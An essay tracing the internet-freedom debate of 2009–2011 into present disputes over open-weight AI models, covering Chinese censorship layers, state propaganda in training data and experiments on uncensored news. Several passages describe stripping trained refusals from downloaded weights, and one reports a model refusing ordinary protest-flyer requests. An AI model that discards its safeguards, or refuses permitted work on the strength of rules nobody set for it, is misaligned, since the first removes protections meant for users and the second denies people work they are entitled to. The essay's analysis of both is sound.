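# Liberation technology as a precedent for open AI models: the internet, encryption and Tor

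## What was the liberation technology debate, and why does open AI revive it?

In *Liberation Technology*, the Stanford political scientist Larry Diamond (2010) defined the term as information and communication tools that can expand people's political, social and economic freedom. It became the label for a dispute over whether the internet, mobile phones and social media helped people living under authoritarian governments or helped the governments. Scholars, activists and diplomats argued about this most intensely between June 2009, when Iranians filled the streets to protest a presidential election, and early 2011, when uprisings spread from Tunisia to Egypt. The dispute also covered encryption and circumvention tools, which let people reach websites their government blocks. The best known of these is Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides who is talking to whom by passing encrypted traffic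 through several relays.

Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. Some companies publish the AI models they train, so anyone can download and run them, and both supporters and opponents of this practice now cite what happened with the internet, encryption and Tor. The older argument had more than two sides, and several participants held milder views than their reputations suggest.

### Diamond's cases

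Diamond used the term "liberation technology" to mean, in practice, computers, the internet, mobile phones and the applications that run on them. Radio and television send one signal from a centre to an audience, while the newer tools let the audience answer, report, film and organise. They also reach many people quickly, which suits groups without money or offices.

Diamond opens with the death of Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old whom police stopped in Guangzhou, in southern China, in March 2003. Sun could not show a temporary living permit, so they sent him to a detention centre, where he died three days later. Officials recorded a heart attack, but an autopsy his parents authorised showed that he had been brutally beaten. A liberal newspaper, the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, published the story on 25 April, and websites and chat rooms spread it across the country. By the end of June, a government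 investigation had found twelve people guilty, and the government had announced that it would close the more than 800 centres where police held rural migrants without papers. Local officials retaliated by jailing an editor, Cheng Yizhong, and three of his colleagues. Cheng was released without charge but lost his job. Xu Zhiyong, who ran their legal defence, posted documents about the case online. The authorities shut his site and in July 2009 arrested him for tax evasion, a charge Diamond considers political.

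Diamond's more hopeful example is Malaysia. Two journalists, Steven Gan and Premesh Chandran, started the online newspaper Malaysiakini in November 1999 with about $9,000. The government dominated print and broadcasting but left the internet fairly free, and the share of Malaysians online rose from 15 per cent in 2000 to 66 per cent in 2009. In March 2008 the ruling coalition lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since independence, and by that July Malaysiakini was the country's most visited news site, with about 2.5 million visitors a month. Diamond finds it hard to separate the effect of online news on the election from the effects of a more effective opposition, the government's blunders and a better-educated electorate.

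State censorship set a harder limit on Charter 08, a manifesto for nineteen democratic reforms in China. More than 300 Chinese intellectuals and activists signed it before its release online on 10 December 2008, and over 5,000 more people, including farmers and factory workers, signed within a month. Officials suppressed mention of it and closed blogs that supported it, including all of bullog.cn, one of the sites through which most of the signatures had come.

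Diamond's article is more cautious than its title suggests. He recalled that the printing press helped the centralised state as well as the Reformation, and that Victorians had expected the telegraph to bring peace. He noted that Tor was popular among Iranians, but also that a government that controls the network can slow it drastically or shut it off. He argued that political organisation, strategy and deeper social and economic forces decide who wins. His own cases support this, since the tools were much the same in China and Malaysia, but the outcomes differed according to how much room each state left for newspapers and opposition parties.

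### From Tehran to Cairo

In June 2009 the Iranian authorities announced a landslide election victory for President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. Supporters of his rival, Mir Hossein Mousavi, used Twitter, Facebook and text messages to spread reports of fraud and calls to demonstrate, and the US State Department asked Twitter to postpone scheduled maintenance to keep the site up. The regime crushed the protests by force. On 21 January 2010 Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, gave a speech in Washington on internet freedom, and two months later Google announced that it was withdrawing its search service from mainland China. Most of the critics published over the following year. The revolt in Tunisia came next. Two weeks after Egypt lost internet access, Clinton (2011) recalled in *Remarks on Internet Freedom* that the shutdown began a few minutes after midnight on 28 January 2011, following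 four days of mass marches.

In the first of her two speeches, *Internet Freedom*, Clinton (2010) borrowed vocabulary from the Cold War. She warned that a new "information curtain" was descending and said that blog posts and viral videos were becoming the samizdat of the day, a reference to the texts that Soviet-bloc dissidents secretly copied and passed around. The analogy implied that if foreign broadcasts and smuggled photocopiers had helped bring down communism, Washington should pay for software that reopens blocked websites. Clinton announced funding for such tools in the speech.

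Clay Shirky, who taught new media at New York University, was known as the movement's optimist. Yet Shirky (2011), in *The Political Power of Social Media*, called this approach almost certainly wrong. He placed his hopes much more in people's ability to coordinate with their neighbours than in their access to foreign news. Governments and armies coordinate through a chain of command, which crowds have historically lacked. Cheap messaging partly compensates for that. In January 2001, Filipino legislators loyal to President Joseph Estrada voted to set aside key evidence at his impeachment trial. Citizens forwarded text messages naming a meeting place and a colour to wear, and over a million people turned out. Estrada was out of office three days after the vote.

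Shirky added a second step, shared awareness, in which each person knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. Before the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, corruption in Chinese construction was an open secret. When badly built schools collapsed on their pupils, parents circulated pictures of the damage and of their own protests, and the corruption became a public fact. The government had tolerated citizens knowing about it, but arrested protesters once everyone knew that others knew too.

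Shirky concluded that this creates a "conservative dilemma" for rulers, because a state that bans popular communication tools hurts its economy and angers people who had no interest in politics. Ethan Zuckerman, then at Harvard, had already made the same point with his "cute cat theory", which holds that a government can block a tool built for dissidents with few consequences, but that blocking a site where everyone shares pictures of cats creates new dissidents. Shirky therefore wanted the United States to defend free speech and assembly everywhere and to expect results over decades. He called this the "environmental" view and contrasted it with the "instrumental" view he found in Clinton's speech.

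### Morozov and his reviewers

Evgeny Morozov grew up in Belarus and spent about three years training bloggers and activists across the former Soviet Union for an organisation funded mostly by Western grants. He set out his doubts in a Carnegie Council talk on his new book, hosted by Joanne Myers and published as *The Net Delusion* (Morozov and Myers, 2011). He said that after the protests of 2009, Iranian state news agencies reposted photographs that protesters had uploaded, circled the unidentified faces in red and asked readers to name them. Officials also studied Facebook and Twitter to learn who knew whom, at home and abroad. He also said the State Department's request to Twitter persuaded several governments that American platforms were instruments of American policy, so they began promoting domestic replacements that they could pressure.

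Morozov also argued that rulers could escape their dilemma by censoring some people more than others, which would let the economy grow without opening up politics. A government could let an investment banker read anything and confine a human rights activist to a few approved sites, telling them apart by the friends and reading habits each reveals online.

Henry Farrell, reviewing Evgeny Morozov's *The Net Delusion* during the Egyptian uprising in 2011, thought the book excellent on Washington's illusions but weak on its own theory. He dismissed predictive censorship as fantasy because he thought advertising technology could never sort people finely enough. Software that reads and classifies individual messages has since become cheap and good, so this objection has held up less well than the rest of his review. His broader complaint was that Morozov stressed how little anyone knew when he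 attacked the optimists, but claimed to know more when he argued that the internet favours dictators.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, raised a different problem in his review for the Internet Governance Project. Morozov accused American policymakers of "cyber-utopianism", a naive faith that online communication emancipates people, and of "internet-centrism", an exaggerated idea of the internet's power to remake society. Mueller thought both charges fair but objected that the book used "internet freedom" in two senses. One was the US foreign policy of spreading the internet abroad in order to spread democracy. The other was a principle about how far states should control what people do online, which a person can hold without expecting any dictator to fall. In Mueller's view, Morozov's evidence counted against the policy, but Morozov wrote as though it discredited the principle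 too.

It is easy to make the same mistake with AI. The US government might support open models to counter its rivals, while a citizen might defend them because she thinks the state shouldn't decide which software she runs. Her reasons would still hold if the government's effort failed.

### Gladwell on weak ties

Malcolm Gladwell (2010), in *Small Change*, doubted that social media did much for protesters. He cited the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that sent volunteers to register black voters in Mississippi. About a quarter of the volunteers dropped out. They believed in the cause as firmly as those who stayed; the difference was that those who stayed had close friends who were also going. Gladwell argued that dangerous activism depends on strong personal ties, while Twitter and Facebook connect acquaintances and attract many people because participation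 requires little. The largest Darfur campaign page on Facebook had 1,282,339 members, who had given an average of nine cents each.

Gladwell also argued that a movement facing a powerful establishment needs a centre that can set strategy and settle quarrels, which networks lack. The Montgomery bus boycott lasted a year because its organisers ran a private carpool with 48 dispatchers and 42 pick-up points. Shirky answered that the point about lazy clicking was correct but irrelevant, since committed people can use the same tools to coordinate action that carries real risk. He had already granted in an earlier debate, *Digital Power and Its Discontents* (Morozov and Shirky, 2010), that hierarchies can act decisively in a way that loose groups cannot.

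Little of Gladwell's case applies directly to AI models. A language model does not connect people to one another, weakly or strongly, so it cannot provide the friend who makes someone brave. It can do the kind of office work the carpool needed, which might help a disciplined organisation with few staff a good deal. Shirky's hopes do not apply directly either. He held that access to conversation matters far more politically than access to information, and a model running alone on a laptop does not put its user in contact with fellow citizens.

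### Control through companies

In *Liberation vs. Control* (2010), Ronald Deibert, who directed the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, and his collaborator Rafal Rohozinski rejected the choice between liberation and control. They described the internet as crowded with rival public, private and criminal authorities, and counted more than forty countries that filtered it. They also listed newer, less crude controls: libel and security laws that frighten people into silence, quiet requests to internet providers, attacks that knock a site offline only during an election or a protest, and malicious software that infiltrates activists' computers. Private firms did much of this work. Skype's Chinese partner, for instance, secretly monitored democracy activists who used its chat service. Because most of these controls are legal or social, Deibert and Rohozinski warned against treating "freedom"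 software as a cure, though they allowed that it could help as part of a wider strategy.

Two of their observations bear closely on AI. They worried about cloud computing, in which a company keeps users' data and programs on its own machines, often in another country and under laws the users have no vote on. They also reported that a spy network had broken into computers in the Dalai Lama's offices, among many other targets, using Gh0st Rat, a tool that anyone could download for free and that had been translated into several languages. Free distribution had helped the stronger side, or at least people whom Chinese officials hired or tolerated.

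Rebecca MacKinnon, then at the New America Foundation, showed how an authoritarian system can feel fairly free to the people inside it. In *Networked Authoritarianism in China and Beyond*, MacKinnon (2010) used the term "networked authoritarianism" for a state in which one party keeps control while people have lively arguments online about the country's problems. Citizens sometimes win a local reform, and the government learns what angers them, but it imprisons those it considers a real threat. She noted that arrests and indictments for "endangering state security" more than doubled in 2008, for the second time in three years, and that most Chinese people seldom heard of such trends. The Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, played a smaller part in censorship than outsiders supposed, because the state could order companies running sites inside the country to delete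 posts.

MacKinnon and the two Canadian-based researchers thus moved the question from what a technology can do to who runs it and which government that operator must obey. AI models differ sharply in both respects.

### Closed models, open weights and running locally

A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Its makers run vast amounts of text through thousands of processors and adjust the numbers until the model predicts the next word well. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters, and the largest models have trillions.

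Users of a closed model depend on its maker, which keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people reach the model only through its service. The company receives every question and can read it, store it, refuse to answer or close the user's account. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so people with suitable hardware can run the model on their own device or server. They can use it without an internet connection and without sending any text to the maker, and the maker cannot take back their copy. They can also train it further to change its behaviour.

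A closed model therefore reproduces the arrangement that worried Deibert and Rohozinski, with a company in the middle that a government can give orders to. Running a model locally removes the company, but the model can keep restrictions the company trained into it. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, users found that it avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity, an American search company, released a version retrained to remove that censorship, which outsiders could not have attempted with a closed model. Stanley (2025) pointed out in *Open vs. Closed* that such repairs may be incomplete, especially when a developer has removed disfavoured material from the training data, which DeepSeek did not release.

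### Tanks, rifles and language models

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), wrote that article as the last of four on whether language models will concentrate power or spread it. He borrowed a distinction from George Orwell, who thought that tanks favour despotism because they are complex, costly and hard to make, while muskets and rifles are "inherently democratic". In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) writes that ChatGPT looked to him like a tank when it appeared in 2022, but that he now sees reasons to hope language models will be more like muskets. He feared a future in which a handful of companies owned the models that everyone uses, and could slant what people learn, shut out customers they or their governments disliked, and monitor everyone's questions. He proposed three things to watch.

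No dissident group can train a leading model from scratch, and most governments would struggle to. Stanley (2025), in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, reported that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, including 25,000 specialised processors. He was encouraged by DeepSeek's much cheaper methods and by signs that increasing scale was bringing smaller returns. Capabilities have kept rising fast since he wrote, so the second reason for optimism no longer holds.

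Another question is who can run a model. Stanley (2025), in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, explained several methods developers use to shrink models. In distillation, they train a small model on the probabilities a large one has learned, which avoids most of the expensive training. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. A "mixture of experts" activates only part of the model for each word. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time. By late 2024, Stanley wrote, a consumer laptop could run a model as powerful as GPT-4.

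Whether people will run their own models is less certain. Stanley quoted Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messenger Signal, as saying that people do not want to run their own servers. Anyone can set up an email server, but nearly everyone uses Gmail or a similar service. Ordinary users can choose what is convenient, but running a model locally may still be the option that matters to a dissident, though it could attract attention if few others do it. By the logic of Zuckerman's cute cat theory, a local model that millions of people use for homework gives better cover than one known for subversion.

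Stanley's third test is whether open models keep up with closed ones. Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, and they soon leaked publicly. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and one researcher described it as the first clearly frontier-level open-weight model with a permissive licence since ChatGPT's release. OpenAI released open weights that August. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed ones.

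Orwell's contrast between rifles and tanks does not quite fit open-weight models, because individuals can use them, like rifles, but only a few rich firms can make them, like tanks. Once a company has published a model, users can keep it for good and copy it at almost no cost. But they depend on those firms, some of them answerable to the Chinese government, to keep publishing new ones. Tor and most encryption software depended less on such firms, since small groups of programmers could write and repair them.

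Like Stanley, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation draws this comparison, based on his work with dissidents. Berg, Pan and Roberts also draw it, based on their study of censorship.

Stanley's guiding question, whom AI will empower, combines two questions that the older debate also tended to mix: whether a tool helps dissidents at all, and whether it helps them more than it helps the state. A tool can help dissidents and still help the state more. Gladwell mostly disputed that the tools helped dissidents at all. Morozov's strongest evidence concerns the second question. The photographs from Tehran showed the world what the police were doing, but the police also used them to identify people to arrest.

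The second test is hard to avoid with a downloadable model, because both sides can have the same file. A lawyer in hiding can use it to draft an appeal without a company reading her work, and the ministry hunting for her can use it to sort a million intercepted messages. Counting the uses on each side would not settle who gains, because that depends on what each side could have done without the model. The ministry might have bought or built something similar anyway, in which case publication added little to its power and a lot to hers. Or it might have had the messages for years and lacked only a cheap way to read them, in which case publication added a lot to its power.

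## Does uncensored information weaken autocrats?

When Clinton compared blog posts to samizdat, she assumed that people who could reach uncensored news would read it, and that reading it would turn them against their rulers. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested both assumptions on students in Beijing between 2015 and 2017. Most students who were given free access to blocked news didn't read it. The researchers paid some students a few dollars to start reading, and those students kept reading after the payments stopped and came to trust their government much less.

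### Free access in Beijing

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports an experiment with 1,807 undergraduates at two universities, most of them at a top-ranked one with a liberal reputation. The researchers set aside 331 students who already used circumvention tools and randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups. One group of 313 received a free 18-month subscription to a fast circumvention tool that normally cost $25 a month. A second group of 650 received the subscription and four months of encouragement to read foreign news. A third group of 328 received only the encouragement, to test whether it changed people's answers by itself, and the remaining 185 students received neither. The researchers logged the foreign sites that subscribers visited, under participant numbers instead of names, and surveyed the students again after six and 18 months. The last survey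 reached 1,372 of the original recruits.

The encouragement came in two phases of two months each. In the first, newsletters introduced students to blocked websites and pointed out that foreign outlets often reported sensitive events differently from Chinese ones. In the second, students took four quizzes. They could find each answer within a couple of minutes on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, which China blocks. A correct answer earned them $2.50.

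Among students who received the tool alone, 55 per cent activated it. At the same time, the researchers gave some students a free account on Youku, a Chinese video service, and 86 per cent activated it within a week. Regular users in the tool-only group spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They spent almost no time on foreign news sites, and this did not change over the 18 months.

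The newsletters made little difference to reading either. Once the quizzes began, encouraged students who had activated the tool read the *New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept up the habit for a year after the payments ended. The newspaper's American subscribers averaged only 12.9 minutes. The students also read more when there was news that Chinese outlets would not carry. Their reading time rose 157 per cent above its average in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about the hidden offshore wealth of politicians and businesspeople.

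These patterns help to explain why access alone did so little. Nearly all the students knew that China censors the internet, but they doubted that foreign news would tell them much they didn't already know, and reading it raised their opinion of it. Chen and Yang consider this underestimate an important cause of the low demand, though they allow that habit, or the one-off effort of getting started, may account for some of the change. Not knowing where to find foreign news can't fully explain the low demand, because the newsletters alone were not enough. Fear seems an unlikely explanation too, since $2.50 changed the students' minds, and 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used the tool to look at pornography at least once despite the logging. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had long treated censorship as a matter of supply, and that readers also need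 someone to tell them where to look.

The encouraged students became willing to pay $1.05 a month more for uncensored access, a rise of 34 per cent. When the free subscription ended, about 23 per cent of them renewed it at a discounted price, while fewer than 1 per cent of the control group bought it. In total, 52 per cent of the encouraged students expected to keep their access, including those who planned to buy another tool. About 21 per cent of the tool-only group also meant to continue, presumably for Google, social media and entertainment, since they hardly read the news.

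Reading foreign news lowered the encouraged students' trust in the central government by 1.58 points on a ten-point scale, or 21 per cent, compared with students who had not read it. They also rated the government's economic performance 1.25 points lower and its political performance 1.31 points lower. When the researchers offered money for accurate forecasts, the encouraged students predicted that China's economy would grow by 5.9 per cent in 2017, 0.9 percentage points less than the others predicted. Among the unexposed students, 21 per cent planned to attend graduate school abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among the encouraged students. But the encouraged students were no more likely to report joining a protest. Disillusioned graduates who emigrate might be less of a problem for an autocrat than those who stay and organise.

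The students passed on little of what they learned. When a student knew about a censored event from foreign news, each roommate's chance of knowing about it rose by only about 12 percentage points. Chen and Yang suggest that uninformed students did not know what to ask, and that informed ones wrongly assumed everyone had already heard. Chen and Yang then simulated the effects across the whole student population. Free access for everyone raised the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers by 3 percentage points, and adding the encouragement raised it by another 30, to 98 per cent. The simulation leaves out the government's response, and Chen and Yang expect that access on that scale would provoke a crackdown. They also warn against generalising from elite students, who may be more curious than other citizens but also have more to gain from the existing order.

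### Fear, friction and flooding

A government that knows most people will not look for forbidden news can tolerate gaps in its firewall. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, built a theory of Chinese censorship on this idea in her 2018 book *Censored*. She sorted the methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people who spread or read forbidden material. It works only on people who know about the threat, and it shows them that the government has something to hide, so the Chinese authorities aim it mainly at journalists, activists and others with an audience. Friction makes information slow, awkward or expensive to reach without forbidding it outright. Flooding means publishing so much government material that people have trouble finding anything else, or lose interest in looking.

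Friction can be mild. At the time of the Beijing experiment, no Chinese law explicitly regulated virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around the firewall by sending traffic through a server abroad. Chen and Yang note that the government cut off some of the cheaper ones during sensitive periods, such as the annual March session of parliament, but left them alone for most of the year, presumably because businesses needed them. Only about 3 per cent of China's internet users regularly bought such tools.

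Flooding takes more work. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, drew on 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts. Both party and commercial newspapers printed them, so a reader who avoided the party press would still have met the same text.

Friction fails when a government suddenly takes away something people already want. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the Hong Kong protests. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), by William Hobbs and Roberts, tracks what Chinese users did next. Millions of people acquired VPNs to get back on Instagram. The VPNs also gave them access to everything else the firewall blocked, and many of the new users joined Twitter and Facebook. They had shown little interest in politics before, but they began reading blocked political pages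 on Wikipedia, following Chinese activists and discussing the Hong Kong protests. This is an example of Zuckerman's cute cat theory. Chen and Yang saw a similar effect on a smaller scale in April 2016, when some of their students noticed that China had blocked *The Economist* and spent much more time reading it.

Evidence from other countries suggests that the internet reduces support for governments that leave it uncensored. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, matched the spread of fast mobile internet to Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as 3G coverage arrived. The effect appeared only where the state did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where the state censored newspapers and television. Corruption scandals, including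 the Panama Papers, raised perceptions of corruption more in places with 3G.

Two findings from the 3G study complicate the hope that information brings down dictators. Mobile internet also hurt elected governments, and in Europe populist parties gained votes while the non-populist opposition did not. Censoring the internet removed the effect, so the governments with most to fear could prevent it. Simple access probably did more in the 3G study than it did for the Beijing students because someone with a new 3G phone and an uncensored connection could come across a scandal while looking for something else. The students had to leave the Chinese apps they used every day and seek out a foreign newspaper.

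Information that people come across by accident can also work in a government's favour. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed people in China short videos about a proposed public security law. Critical videos raised the share willing to send objections to the government by 6.6 percentage points, and nationalist videos lowered it by 4.8 points. Whoever decides which videos people see can therefore push opinion either way.

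### Berg's prediction and the reply

In *AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism*, published in The Wall Street Journal in May 2026, Cameron Berg argued that language models would do what broadcasts and smuggled manuscripts could not. Berg runs Reciprocal Research, a nonprofit that studies AI cognition. In his view, a model has to learn how people weigh evidence and follow an argument to predict the writing of philosophers, historians and scientists well, so it picks up the habits of free inquiry whether or not its maker wants it to. Unlike Radio Free Europe, which sent everyone the same programme, a chatbot responds to one person's doubts for as long as that person wants to discuss them. The Great Firewall controls channels such as websites, search results and social media, but Berg thinks censors have no similar way to block private conversations. He adds that a government that trains its models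 to avoid the truth about politics will make them less capable.

Berg's examples suggest a less hopeful conclusion, because the companies could end all of their chatbots' conversations at once, even though no other user saw them. In 2017 BabyQ, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, answered that it did not love the Communist Party. In February 2023 another chatbot, ChatYuan, called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression. BabyQ disappeared from the service, and ChatYuan was suspended within 72 hours of its launch. Berg expects the strongest effect from American models running freely inside China, but China began blocking ChatGPT in the same month that ChatYuan was suspended.

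In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Rory Truex asked Roberts and Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of political communication who often works with her, whether AI would favour citizens or governments. Roberts had read Berg's essay and recalled hearing much the same about social media, which people then used both to organise and to repress. She thinks AI has for now concentrated information again, because a few companies run the best models and everyone goes to them for answers, much as people once relied on a handful of television channels. China can block the foreign services and regulate the domestic ones, and most people will use what is left. Pan doubts that any technology inherently favours either side, and said that people's attention is limited however much text the models produce.

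Both also doubted that censorship has made Chinese models weak in general. These models perform very well on science and other subjects far from politics, and the best open-weight models now come from China, which is hard to reconcile with Berg's claim that a censored model can't keep up. Censorship does cause problems where politics comes up unexpectedly. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused or made mistakes when she used it to analyse Chinese legal documents. She also described the political scientist Eddie Yang's argument that censorship can weaken the censor's own software. If people have stopped writing sensitive things, the software has few examples to learn from, and it may fail to delete such writing in a crisis, when it suddenly appears.

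Lukianoff and Thierer endorsed Berg's essay and used it to argue against American AI laws, which they fear will push domestic developers towards timid and evasive models. They took his view of China as given. Roberts's objection to that view applies to any closed model, but Pan made an exception for open weights, which she thought gave people more power to use AI for their own purposes. The size of that gain depends on where the censorship is applied.

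### Where the censorship sits

Chinese law makes companies responsible for what their models produce, as it already did for websites. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, report that 238 services completed the filing process in 2024. Regulators keep checking after release. During a 2025 campaign, they said that BaiChuan, a developer, had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for political and pornographic material.

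Censorship of a model starts with its training data. Developers drop documents that contain blacklisted keywords or come from blacklisted sites. According to Berg, they may not use a source unless 96 per cent of its content passes as safe. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, add that the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has built a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text for companies to train on. A model cannot describe an event if its training data contained no account of it, unless somebody supplies one.

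Next, developers train the finished model to decline certain questions. They collect examples of acceptable answers and refusals and adjust the weights until the model imitates them. The regulator reportedly expects a company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the party. Berg says the required refusal rate is above 95 per cent.

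The last layer is a separate program in the app that scans the conversation and can delete an answer the model has already given. Reporters from the *Financial Times* watched the Chinese model Yi-large criticize Xi Jinping in a reply, which was then replaced by a refusal. Pan was planning a family visit to the Great Wall and asked DeepSeek about one section of it. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the app erased the whole conversation, including the ticket prices and opening times.

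| Layer | Does it come with downloaded weights? | What a user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps and slant from the training data | Yes | Train the model on the missing material, or paste documents into the conversation |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Yes | Retrain the model, or find and disable the internal patterns that trigger refusals |
| Filters and hidden instructions in the app | No, the company keeps them on its servers | Nothing further, once the model runs locally |

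Downloading a Chinese model removes only the app's filters, so the model itself is still censored. But one skilled group can retrain it and share the result with everyone else, as Perplexity did with R1. Berg describes a European team that compressed R1 and removed its censorship, and he says it then answered freely on every topic Beijing had tried to suppress. He takes this as proof that the censorship was just a cage around a thinking mind. But it shows only that R1's developers had not filtered everything the team asked about out of the training data. Other developers might, as Stanley warned.

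Pan and Xu's measurements give some idea of how much each layer matters. They asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent, while the American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered much less than whether the model came from China. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. If missing Chinese-language text were the main cause, asking in English should have helped more. Pan and Xu infer that companies deliberately restrict their models to comply with the rules, although they caution that their comparison can't prove it. ChatGLM's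 low refusal rate fits this explanation, because the version they tested predates the 2023 measures, but the model's university origins might also account for it.

This is fairly good news for people who download models, because it is easier to remove deliberate refusals than to add missing knowledge. Wrong answers are a worse problem. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. Berg emphasised one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A reader who doesn't know about Liu would have no warning that this is false. But Berg overstated the problem when he wrote that the Chinese systems "actively fabricated". Fabrication was one of three kinds of error that Pan and Xu described, along with disputing the question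 and leaving out the key facts. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong only 8 per cent of the time, which is within the American models' range.

### Chinese propaganda in American models

Waight and colleagues found that American models also carry Chinese state influence, so a user can't fully avoid it by downloading one. Companies everywhere train on text from the open web, and the Chinese government has filled much of the Chinese-language web with its own material. In CulturaX, a public collection of training text, the researchers matched 3.1 million Chinese documents to articles that the state had scripted or promoted. That is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the collection, and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24 per cent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came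 from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in. Roberts, who co-wrote the study, had written about flooding as a way to distract human readers, and the study found the same material reaching models.

To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on scripted news. After just 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model switched from describing China as an autocracy to calling it a democratic country.

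The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the answers those models gave in two languages. They asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers and removed the labels. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to Beijing 75 per cent of the time. On other subjects, they picked each language about equally often. In a larger test judged by a language model, the figure for Chinese politics was 88 per cent for Claude Opus and 84 per cent for GPT-4o. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked. Across 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere, models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language when the country had less press freedom.

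These percentages measure how often one answer was kinder than the other, not how much kinder it was, and the kinder answer may still be accurate. In August 2026, the public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. In an earlier NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods, the chatbots were far more likely to repeat the falsehoods in Mandarin than in English. A model can reject an invented story and still describe the party in the party's own terms, which is probably harder to notice.

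Some American models also refuse to criticise foreign rulers. Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten commercial models in English from Australia. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the models refused, on average, 34 per cent of requests to criticise political targets in countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent in freer countries. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, wrote every protest flyer the board requested against Donald Trump and King Charles but none of the five against Xi. It justified one refusal by saying that criticising leaders could be illegal in China, although the request came from Australia. Five requests per leader is a small sample. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused nothing. According to PBS's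 *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the board could not determine the cause but suggested either bias in the training data or companies' caution about legal risk.

So a Chinese dissident who chooses an American open-weight model for free speech could find it won't draft her flyer. She could retrain it or look for a version someone else has retrained. Asking in English should get her less flattering answers about the government, but it would not have helped with the flyer, because the board asked in English too.

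### Safety methods in a censor's hands

Ball and Hackemann conclude from cases like these that AI "alignment" is a dual-use technology, and that safety researchers who improve it are unintentionally improving censorship. Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Researchers filter dangerous material out of training data, train models to refuse requests for bomb recipes and put filters around the finished product. A censor needs the same techniques and only has to supply a different list of forbidden subjects.

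Open weights make the dilemma sharper. Safety researchers worry that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, as Perplexity stripped the censorship from R1, and some are looking for safeguards that survive retraining. If they succeed, a Chinese developer could use the same method to make its model's political refusals permanent. Ball and Hackemann consider the libertarian argument that tricking a model past its restrictions helps protect freedom, much as VPNs do. They don't accept that alignment research should stop, because models without safeguards would help criminals and could harm vulnerable users. They ask for competition among many models, independent audits and public tests for censorship. They also concede that a government has cruder options, such as banning a foreign model.

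Competition is probably the most useful of these remedies for someone living under an autocrat. She can learn from an audit that a model leaves things out, but she needs another model to find out what they are.

### Do people learn about politics by accident?

Even a model that gives completely candid answers helps only people who ask it questions, and the students in Chen and Yang's study did not seek out political information when they had access to it. A chatbot might get around this, since people use it for homework, cooking and contracts, and some of those conversations will touch on politics. A student who asks for help with an essay on the 1980s may read about the Tiananmen protests without having planned to.

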